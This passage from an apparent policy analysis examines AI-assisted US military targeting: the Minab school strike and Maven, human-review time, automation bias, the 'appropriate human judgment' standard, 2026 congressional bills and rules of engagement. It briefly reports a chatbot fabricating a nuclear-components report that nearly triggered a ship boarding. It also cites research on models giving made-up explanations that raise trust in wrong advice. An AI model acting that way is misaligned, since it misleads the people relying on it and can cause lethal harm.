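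Those officials have consistently said that the data was outdated. Less than two weeks after the strike, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the building as a military target. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a fence was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and blue and pink walls. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). In a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from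 Virginia, complained that officials had kept revalidating the school as a military target for years.

The evidence about AI is weaker, and the sources disagree. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build and check target lists. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. The officials said the old record went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

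CNN had reported a different account in July. Its three sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did alert staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored the alerts for "expediency". According to Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, staff felt safe because the machine gave no warning. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in one program and the misplaced trust was in another, but the two failures need different rules. Ignored alerts call for an order that nobody may approve a target while an alert is open, while missing alerts call for a named person to check the age of the data.

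The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that it had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. This conclusion does not depend on which account is correct.

Software might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, would have revealed the school. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for signs that a target is invalid, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies already. The false information at Minab came from a human database, so a separate incident is a better example of an error introduced by AI. According to Torpey, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that fabricated a report of nuclear weapon components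 on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

### How long each reviewer has

A thousand targets in a day sounds like too many for people to have considered properly. Whether it was depends on how many people did the considering:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × minutes available ÷ number of targets

At 1,000 targets a day, a single officer approving every target would have about 86 seconds for each. With 20 people on duty at all times, each would have about 29 minutes per target. If those 20 split the day into two shifts, each would have about 14 minutes. Al-Monitor (2026) reports an estimate that the campaign slowed and settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which would give 20 people on duty at all times between 58 and 96 minutes per target.

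The approvals did not all have to happen on the day of the strikes, either. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand. Twenty people on duty for 48 hours would have 58 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, which is enough to look at a recent satellite photograph. The pace of the strikes alone therefore does not prove that anyone approved the list without checking it. Proving that would require knowing how many officers approved targets and how long they spent on each one, and the Pentagon has not published either figure.

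One staffing figure has become public. Officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. If that person had worked for 48 hours without sleep, they would have had less than three minutes for each of the first day's targets. Ten people dividing the list would have had 29 minutes per target. This check, at least, could not have covered the whole list. No member of any such team reviewed the Minab site.

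Maven's supporters often cite exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. If the output was the same, the human time behind each target fell by a factor of about 100. Most of the time saved had probably gone into gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the original Maven project, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. But 3 percent of 2,000 people's time equals 60 people analysing full time. Even if the software took over all of the gathering, 20 people would have only a third as much time for analysis. This estimate is very rough, because Cukor's percentages were a remark in an interview and may not fit the 2003 cell. Still, it suggests that less analysis went into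 each target, unless the software's own analysis makes up the difference.

### Automation bias and CSET's advice

Having time to review a recommendation helps only if the reviewer is prepared to doubt it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that an automated system is right even when one's own senses suggest otherwise. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this bias as well documented and gives the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems as examples. It does not estimate the size of the effect. The report makes overreliance on Maven plausible, but it cannot show that overreliance caused a particular strike or how many minutes of review would prevent overreliance.

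Language models may make the problem worse. Probasco and colleagues point to research in which models generated made-up explanations for their recommendations. These explanations matched users' expectations rather than how the model had reached its answer, and they made people more willing to accept wrong advice. An officer who asks the software to justify a target could therefore become more confident without being better informed.

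Organisations can also be biased, by assuming that a faster tool needs fewer people. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams may or may not have been related to AI, but they are the kind of staff reduction that Probasco and colleagues warn about.

They make five recommendations:

- Commanders should set the time, place and conditions in which staff may use a decision aid, and change or withdraw permission when conditions change.
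- Operators should receive thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations should pass examinations for an official qualification.
- Units that use decision aids should go through regular certification.
- Units should have a "Responsible AI officer", similar to the officers who run military safety programs, to spread knowledge and report problems.
- That officer should document flaws in the system and mistakes by its users.

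They point to the Navy's practice for the Phalanx gun as a general model for governing decision aids. Crews may switch on the gun's automatic setting only under strict conditions and with a well-known protocol. The comparison is imperfect because a decision aid has no such switch, and people use it all day. Someone would have to define what counts as turning it off, such as a ban on using its rankings for targets in towns.

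Training and qualification would have addressed one of the failures Bloomberg's sources described, the mistaken belief that Maven flagged stale records. It would also be a large undertaking, with 50,000 new users in under nine months. None of the five recommendations would have corrected the database, although an officer whose job was to follow up on reported problems might have found the 2019 note.

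ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that speed and automation bias turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It proposes a simpler rule, under which Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. The rule is meant for autonomous weapons and would not have helped in Minab, where the missiles were flying to coordinates that people had approved. The reviewers there probably had a day or two, and they needed a current photograph more than extra time.

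### Is it only staff work?

Many officers would say that none of this needs a new policy. Commanders have always relied on staff to find targets, rank them and propose weapons, and nobody calls the resulting lists autonomous. Targeting doctrine requires the commander to give final approval whether the list came from staff or software. The Defense Department official who spoke to NOTUS took this view, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

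A 1999 airstrike that closely resembles the Minab case, but involved no AI, gives this argument some support. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps to identify what it thought was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The building was the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, and the strike killed three people.

Existing practice also covered the check that failed at Minab. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, The New York Times reported. On the evidence so far, the strike was mainly a failure to follow an existing rule. That is one of the six kinds of policy gap, but a new clause about AI would not close it. Crootof (2026) assigns responsibility the same way in *Blame the Pentagon, Not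 AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

The argument is weaker when software comes between people who are supposed to check each other. An instruction to verify old data does not settle whether the absence of a software warning counts as verification. Bloomberg reported that some users thought Maven would catch the problem, while Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for it. Others can at least ask a captain on the staff when he last looked at the building, and he will know if he never has.

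When producing targets took a staff of 2,000, doctrine could also leave the pace of targeting to the commander's discretion, because the size of the staff limited it. That limit worked as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. Now that 20 people can produce as many targets, someone has to decide how many one officer may approve in a shift, and whether the number of reviewers must rise with the number of targets. Someone also has to decide how old a record may be before it must be checked, who checks it, and what an approver must see on the screen. A commander cannot sensibly settle these questions on the first day of a war with 1,000 targets waiting. Each is a policy gap wherever no binding order answers it.

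Central Command may have such orders. Kaine asked Hegseth in a letter what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for officials to review it afterwards, and gave him until August 14 to reply. If the procedures exist, the failure at Minab was that people didn't follow them, and the remedy is to enforce them.

According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's standard for weapons to planning software. But the bill does not describe what that judgment would involve, and an officer with a ranked list and 86 seconds could claim to be exercising it.

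## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The standard in the Senate's bill comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive has used the phrase since 2012 without defining it. It is the Pentagon's closest thing to a general rule on how much people must take part when a machine attacks.

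### What the directive asks of people

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads "appropriate levels of human judgment" as requiring people to decide "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but not to control it by hand. In her example, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote in *The NDAA*, a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which then operates by itself. Horowitz reads the phrase the same way.

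Other clauses make the phrase somewhat more specific. The Department of Defense requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires a weapon to stop or request input when an engagement overruns its intended time or area. An inspector can check all of these requirements. But the directive sets no minimum amount of judgment, so an inspector could pass a weapon on every check and still be unsure whether people had exercised enough judgment.

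A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that an operator "has always been in the loop." The directive does not require this, so the official may have been describing how US forces use their weapons in practice. The difference matters because commanders can change a practice quickly, while a change to the directive needs senior approval and an explanation to Congress.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the phrase undefined. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that the appropriate level varies across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A rule loose enough for a ship's gun to stop a volley of missiles at sea would be reckless for a drone that finds and attacks trucks in a town.

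Ramos (2026), who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a similar distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. He would leave lethal decisions in close ground combat to people, because a child crouching by a road might be playing or planting a bomb.

Ramos's own experience shows that human judgment can fail too. In August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He had approved the engagement after several sources agreed, which is more than most proposed standards would require. He accepts that software that flags contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome.

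This flexibility makes it hard to show that a program has chosen too low a level of human judgment. The directive leaves the level open, so the phrase creates a policy gap unless another binding order sets the level for each weapon and each mode.

### Judgment and control

Many supporters of an international treaty prefer "meaningful human control" to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The same weapon can meet one standard and fail the other. ARI draws on Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts's research into air defences to describe what makes human oversight meaningful. Operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and what is happening around it, and be able to question its output.

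Those conditions mostly concern the time just before the weapon fires, but a commander can exercise judgment much earlier. Horowitz describes a missile that looks for its target after the pilot can no longer recall it. The missile can meet the judgment standard if the commander and pilot had good reasons to launch it at that place and time, even though it would fail a control standard that required somebody to be able to stop it.

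Bode and Watts concluded that decades of automation had already made human control of air defences "meaning-less" in practice. If they are right, a strict standard of "meaningful human control" would rule out weapons that armed forces have used for decades, which is close to the US objection to the phrase. Their conclusion is also a reason to doubt that armed forces supervise these weapons as well as they assume.

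### Four ways to make the standard exact

A more exact standard could require human judgment before activation, a person's approval of each engagement, a minimum time to decide, or a grade for each system. The table applies these options to a missile-defence battery with an automatic mode, a loitering munition that selects its target after launch, and software that gives an officer a ranked list of targets.

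| Standard | Missile-defence battery | Loitering munition | Ranked target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before activation | Works until the airspace changes | Works for short flights over small areas | Has no clear moment of activation |
| Approval of each engagement | Fails in a large attack | Fails when the enemy jams the link | Careless approval is enough |
| Five-second minimum | Probably exempt | Of little use without a link | Far too short |
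| Coons-Reed levels | Mostly exempt | Level 2, like most lethal weapons | Coverage is unclear |

Sayler and Horowitz read the current directive as requiring **judgment before activation**. This suits a missile-defence battery, because the commander can find out which aircraft are due in the area before allowing automatic fire. But the commander also has to know what activation does. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, not to fire, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft. According to a study of the accidents, cited by ARI, the director either did not know that the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

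A commander's judgment about a loitering munition can become outdated while the munition is still in flight. Suppose the commander confirms that there is no civilian traffic within 5 kilometres of the centre of a target area. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can reach the centre from the edge in six minutes, so the judgment may no longer hold for a munition that circles for half an hour. Limits on area and flight time would help, and the directive calls for them but gives no numbers. The standard hardly works for a ranked target list. Staff use the software all day, and a sensible decision to switch it on in the morning does not include checking whether the 140th target is a school.

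**Approval of each engagement** is the test the Pentagon official described. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an officer who approves interceptions one at a time has three seconds for each. The loitering munition allows more time but needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. ARI, which wants to keep people in the loop, accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational argument for autonomy. A ranked target list passes this test easily, but the test is too weak to rule out strikes like the one on the school in Minab, which officers approved.

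ARI's five-second rule would set **a minimum decision time**, which commanders could waive if they notified Congress. ARI cites research suggesting that people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers in automated cars. Checking for traffic is easier than working out whether a radar track is an airliner, so the minimum for a weapon may well be longer.

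ARI also argues that with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, operators could not process and override a recommendation in time. By that reasoning, its five-second minimum is too short. ARI calls the figure a conservative floor and agrees that time alone does not guarantee oversight. However, the exemption for time-critical defence would probably exclude the Patriot from the rule, even though ARI uses the Patriot accidents to help justify the rule.

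A five-second wait matters little for a loitering munition with a radio link, because it can circle. Without a link, the weapon would have to either give up the attack or wait five seconds for an operator who cannot reply. The rule would do little for target lists, because one officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes at five seconds each.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Democratic U.S. Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced in June, **grades systems** by risk. It defines two "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons. Level 1 applies if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 applies if the risk would be moderate or high.

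The bill's levels are levels of risk, not of human judgment. The bill sets no extra duties for operators at Level 2, and weapons at both levels go through the same reviews. Nearly any weapon with an explosive warhead would be at Level 2, so the levels would also do little to distinguish a munition used over an empty sea from the same munition used over a city. They would work better if each came with requirements, such as a maximum flight time or a second person to confirm the target.

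The Coons-Reed bill also has wide exceptions. A supervised battery that intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks on materiel targets would be exempt from the reviews and from the general duty to exercise appropriate judgment. Directive 3000.09 exempts such a battery only from senior review, and only for local defence. The bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment would still apply, though shooting down a missile may not count as lethal force.

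Another clause in the bill requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, which would be hard to do with a loitering munition that loses its link. The defense secretary could still use an unmonitored weapon after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than continuously supervised alternatives, provided no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. This test is demanding, and it is probably the most useful idea in the bill because it makes the Pentagon compare the autonomous weapon with what it would otherwise use.

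The bill's treatment of target lists is confused. It requires reviews of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which should include software that ranks targets, but it exempts systems "that are not weapon systems". If the software is covered, its level depends on whether it uses certain private data and how badly a failure would affect its mission. The criteria for software omit risk to civilians, which is the main reason to worry about a bad target list.

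Judgment before activation is the most workable of the four standards for weapons, if a binding order states the area, duration and kinds of target the judgment covers, and what would end it early. Target lists also need a rule that whoever approves them must know where the information came from, how old it is and who last checked it. None of the four standards requires this.

### The bills of June and July 2026

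Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, which makes the act a convenient place for rules that might not pass on their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted a text that largely followed the Coons-Reed bill and took substantial parts from a bill by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force.

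The committee text endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added requirements to it:

- operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its use of force
- fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control
- controllers must receive adequate monitoring data
- the system must keep records of target selection data and logic

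The text would also have put the directive's review process into law and made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for realistic tests against enemies who adapt. In its budget request for the year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

Most of the added requirements resemble those in Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This definition is closer to meaningful human control than the directive is. But the duties to allow supervision, intervention and manual control each apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a missile without a radio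 link and argue that its design made intervention inappropriate. The qualification may be necessary for missiles that U.S. forces already use, but it brings back the vague word "appropriate", which the definition was supposed to clarify.

The committee text would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill has a detailed version, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, and it requires a report when a system selects a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacks. If an officer removed a school from a ranked target list before an attack, the mistake would still be recorded. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal, and the defense secretary would brief Congress on the findings in secret at least twice a year. This provision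 would do more than any other in the 2026 bills to show whether human judgment was working, because it would count the errors that people caught.

The committee text banned using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Coons-Reed bill mentioned only launch. Neither would stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed to ban in a separate bill on June 2. A president could therefore personally decide to launch while relying on a target list ranked by software, which would have the same weaknesses as any other ranked list.

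Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed stricter rules in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. His bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. It would also fix two weaknesses in the 2023 directive. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt from advanced review only if it could not operate autonomously, so a promise never to use that mode would no longer be enough. A drone that lost communications could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The loitering munition therefore could not choose new targets while jammed, which would prevent some attacks.

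Schiff's bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, which for a company's drones could be a general a thousand miles away. That officer would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" without seeing what the company commander sees. The bill's design, review and testing rules cover AI that prioritises or recommends targets only when it is part of a weapon system, so software that ranks targets on a headquarters server would probably fall outside them. A separate list of prohibited uses covers any AI the department uses, including for planning and intelligence analysis, and forbids uses that violate the law of armed conflict. But the bill exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons from that list, so it is unclear whether the list applies to target-ranking software.

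Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, took a simpler approach in his U.S. House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, dated July 15. It would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. Lethal uses would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone would satisfy this requirement. The bill would exempt missile defences.

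The most original part of Beyer's bill is a five-year requirement to verify every target with a second source, or with data not generated exclusively by AI. It is the only one of these proposals to set a standard of evidence for each target, and it should apply to ranked lists as well as weapons. It might also rule out most loitering munitions that choose their own targets for those five years, since nobody can verify a target before the munition has found it. But it would not necessarily have prevented the strike in Minab. The false record there came from a human-compiled database, so it already counted as data that AI had not generated, but a second source also has to be recent to be useful.

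### Where the defence bill stands

The House committee's version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with 90 days in the White House order, and left most of the content to the department. It did require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force, in words much like Beyer's. The Senate version was far more detailed, but as Basumallik and colleagues point out, it did not directly address the directive's waiver, so it was unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip a review for urgent military need. They suggest that Congress could let any detailed rules expire after one or two years and then reconsider them. This would address part of the argument for a flexible standard, because lawmakers could correct a bad definition before it became permanent.

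The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes sections on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. It authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which it described as a product of that bill and the one its own members had approved in June.

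As of December 9, the negotiated text was still a bill. The Senate committee's judgment requirements, incident repository and nuclear ban will bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes them. Until then, program offices and commanders have to work with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," which the directive does not define.

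## Rules of engagement and the authority to use an autonomous system

US policy gives commanders little help in applying the human-judgment standard. It covers who approves an autonomous weapon in much more detail than who may order its use and within what limits.

### Deveraux's case for rules on use

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026), an Army major at the US Army War College, finds a policy gap in Directive 3000.09, which explains how the Pentagon develops, tests and approves autonomous weapons but gives commanders very little guidance on when, where and how to use them. The directive is short but uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. Its general instruction to operators is to take appropriate care and follow the law and their rules of engagement, which would be good advice for any weapon. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who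 complained in 2021 that existing policies "are not specific enough".

The directive leaves such rules to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services, and Deveraux does not check whether their manuals contain any.

The US Standing Rules of Engagement, which cover all US military operations abroad, also answer part of his question, perhaps by accident. Just Security notes that the latest version dates from 2005, seven years before the directive. The officers who wrote it were probably not thinking of a drone that hunts for trucks. According to the redacted copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released, the rules are "designed to be permissive". A commander may use any lawful weapon available unless it needs higher approval or an approved measure restricts it. Once the Pentagon has fielded an autonomous weapon, a commander who has one may therefore use it on a mission without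 asking, unless one of those exceptions applies. Regional commands keep their own additions to the rules on a classified network, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them limit this use.

### Four pillars over a supply route

Deveraux proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, and applies them to three kinds of mission. One is terrain denial, traditionally done with mines. In his example, loitering munitions monitor a road that the enemy must use to bring up ammunition and fuel, and attack convoys on it. Operators could switch off this "aerial minefield" to let neutral traffic through, or move it elsewhere. It would still need senior review, because the directive's exclusion for mines does not cover guided munitions.

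**Certification** means one organisation is responsible for the doctrine and training, and operators earn a formal qualification. Deveraux models this on the Army's course for joint fires observers, which combines classroom work with graded simulated missions. For the supply route, certified operators would work in the headquarters that plans the minefield.

Authority means that a published order states which commander may activate the weapons. Deveraux also wants policy to affirm that a trained and certified staff exercises appropriate judgment when it plans a lawful attack through the normal process. That would give commanders a clear test, although a staff can complete every step of the process carelessly.

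The Pentagon could forbid certain targets, and each staff would set further restrictions by completing a checklist. The checklist would cover flight paths, engagement areas, how long a weapon may operate without human contact, and the tactical reason for using it, such as jammed communications. Over the supply route, these restrictions might allow the munitions to attack only at hours that suit friendly operations, and only when they detect three or more vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier.

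These conditions are too loose. Three trucks together could be an aid convoy, and civilians need fuel too. Deveraux suggests elsewhere that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones, but this would exempt much of the traffic he wants to stop. In another version of the aerial minefield, he limits the munitions to armoured or tracked vehicles, which is much safer but would let most supply trucks through.

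Accountability covers what happens after a mistake. Deveraux wants investigators with technical expertise and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one for military aviation. He acknowledges that munitions over a distant road might strike without anyone knowing. Commanders would need a digital record of every munition they had activated, and surveillance flights to find out what the munitions had hit.

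### How high to hold release authority

Deveraux warns that letting only the defense secretary or a regional commander release these weapons would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon", which units would seldom get to use. He would vary the level of command that holds release authority by theatre and weapon, as the Army does for long-range missiles and scatterable mines. A joint task force or division might control munitions that fly deep into enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion might control the less controversial ones.

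Permission to use force can come too late. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), an Army text for military lawyers, explains that a request to change the rules of engagement climbs the chain of command and that any headquarters on the way can refuse it. A fuel convoy would be long gone by the time an answer came. In *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Navy commander describes a worse, fictional case. A US destroyer sails past a Chinese-held reef with its Aegis air-defence system set to require an operator's permission before firing, a normal peacetime precaution. The crew has less than five seconds' warning of supersonic missiles, and the ship is lost. Montgomery also describes the opposite danger, that an accidental launch in those waters could look like an American attack on China.

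The level of authority required to use an autonomous weapon should depend on how much damage a mistake could do, which varies by place as well as by weapon. A battalion could reasonably control a munition in open desert during a declared war, while the same munition near a neutral border might need a four-star commander's approval.

The Standing Rules already provide a way to do this. According to the handbook, some "supplemental measures" permit weapons or tactics that are otherwise off limits, and only the president, the defense secretary or a regional commander can approve them. Lower commanders can use only measures that add restrictions. The secretary could put autonomous attacks in the first group, then authorize them theatre by theatre and allow regional commanders to delegate that authority. For a new kind of weapon, this is a safer default than the present one, and not every decision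 would have to be made in Washington.

Deveraux's checklist fits less neatly. The handbook advises lawyers to keep tactics and safety steps out of rules of engagement, and puts boundary lines and control points in an operation order's coordinating instructions. A boundary mostly prevents confusion between units when infantry use it, but it may be the main thing keeping a munition that chooses its own targets away from a town, so changing it can matter as much as changing the rules of engagement. An order that treats the boundary as an ordinary tactical detail should at least specify who may move it.

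### Is a person always in control?

Deveraux writes that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because people design the weapons, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He would redefine the "loop" to include all of those decisions. Under that definition, there could be no weapon that nobody controls.

That makes his claim true by definition, but much less useful. If every weapon is under control, the word "control" no longer distinguishes a munition that watches one road for ten minutes from one that roams a province all day. Landmines would also count as controlled, and Deveraux cites them as a precedent because people choose where to lay them and how much weight sets them off, though he notes that the victims are sometimes not military.

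His argument does show that people remain responsible for what these weapons do. But human control weakens as the search area and flight time grow. Pentagon leaders seem to have taken this view of an earlier weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which searched for its own targets. It passed its tests, but Work says the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially on longer flights over larger areas.

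Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, two AI analysts, argue that many automated systems act too quickly for anyone to challenge them. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke compare a partnership between humans and such systems to a minotaur, with the machine as the head and the human as the body. Deveraux largely accepts this arrangement for missile defence and concludes that the important human decisions come before activation. That conclusion is right, but a commander who decides early has less information.

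Other critics doubt that machines can tell whom they may attack. The philosopher Leonard Kahn says "there is no algorithm" for identifying a combatant, and doubts that a machine could tell whether someone is surrendering or wounded. Sparrow adds that even a machine that could reliably distinguish combatants from civilians might not recognise a legitimate target. Deveraux replies that this problem concerns attacks on people, and that Sparrow himself accepts that questions of surrender seldom arise in some kinds of warfare. This reply is more convincing for a weapon that hunts submarines than for one used over a supply route, where every truck may have a driver who could surrender.

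### What the rules ask a soldier to decide

Rules of engagement rest on a few concepts, most of which require judgments about people. For a machine to follow the rules, a force must translate each concept into something sensors can measure.

| Concept | Meaning in US rules | What a machine can check | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | An attack on US forces, or force that impedes their mission | A missile launch or an incoming track | Who fired, at whom, and whether by mistake |
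| Hostile intent | A threat of imminent force | Speed, heading, distance, radar signals | What the other side means to do |
| Declared hostile force | A group that units may attack without waiting for a hostile act | A match with known enemy equipment | Membership without uniforms; surrender; wounds |
| Positive identification | Reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military one | Resemblance to a known type | Whether attacking this one is legitimate |
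| Self-defence | Necessary and proportionate force against a hostile act or intent | Whether the threat is still approaching | How much force is enough |
| Expected civilian harm | Likely deaths, injuries and damage to weigh against the military gain | Blast radius, distance to listed buildings | Who is inside, and whether the gain justifies the harm |

Hostile intent is the hardest concept to translate into software. The Standing Rules state that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", and that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Before firing on an aircraft in self-defence, US forces should consider whether it might be civilian, lost, in distress, hijacked or carrying a defector. Software can compare an aircraft's track with flight plans and check for a distress signal, but it can get little information from a damaged airliner whose radio has failed.

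Allies also disagree about when soldiers may use force in self-defence. Gaston (2017) explains that most European countries base self-defence on domestic law and read it narrowly, which can limit how their soldiers respond to ambiguous threats. If a coalition shared one air-defence program, no single threshold for hostile intent would satisfy every member.

Autonomous systems are better suited to engaging declared hostile forces, because troops may attack such forces once identified, without waiting for them to act. In a declared war, "attack tanks of this model inside this box" is close to a rule that software can apply. It still needs an exception for crews who have surrendered.

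A restriction on an autonomous mode may not clearly apply in self-defence. Supplemental measures limit the force used to accomplish a mission, but never a commander's right to defend the unit. Suppose a regional commander uses one to forbid the automatic mode on a drone system, and enemy drones then attack a unit that has the system. The unit's commander could argue that the ban no longer applies, since the rules permit "all necessary means available" in self-defence. A commander who restricts an autonomous mode should therefore state in the order whether the restriction still holds under attack.

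Estimates of civilian harm depend on correct identification of the target. The US military's *Damage Estimate Methodology* says that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. If software mistakes an aid truck for an ammunition truck, the analyst may therefore count the driver as an enemy and leave him out of the estimate. Fewer people may now be available to notice such a mistake. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) says that Hegseth abolished "civilian environment teams" and other safeguards meant to limit harm to civilians.

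### A classifier that is right 95% of the time

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use Deveraux's supply route in a day and 50 of them are hostile. A classifier on the munitions labels each vehicle "hostile" or "harmless", and it labels 95% of each kind correctly.

- It correctly labels 95% of the 50 hostile vehicles, or 47.5 on average.
- It wrongly labels 5% of the 950 harmless vehicles as hostile, which is also 47.5.
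- Of the 95 vehicles it calls hostile, half are harmless.

The classifier is as accurate as advertised. Because harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, a small error rate on harmless vehicles produces as many "hostile" labels as a high success rate on hostile ones.

If a commander requires at least 90% of the "hostile" labels to be correct, without missing more hostile vehicles than before, the system can apply about 52.8 such labels, 47.5 of them correct and 5.3 wrong. Those 5.3 mistakes among 950 non-hostile vehicles are a false-alarm rate of about 0.56%, one-ninth of the earlier rate. For 99% of the labels to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.05%. Engineers usually cannot achieve this just by making the classifier stricter, because it would then miss more hostile vehicles. They would need better sensors, more views of each vehicle or a better model.

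Moving the munitions can reduce labeling errors more than improving the software. On a road where half the vehicles are hostile, 95% of the same classifier's "hostile" labels would be correct, compared with about 9% where only five in 1,000 are hostile. Limiting the area or time of use therefore also limits error, as long as it keeps the munitions where most of the traffic is hostile. This supports Deveraux's emphasis on restrictions. A test result from one place may also be a poor guide to performance in another.

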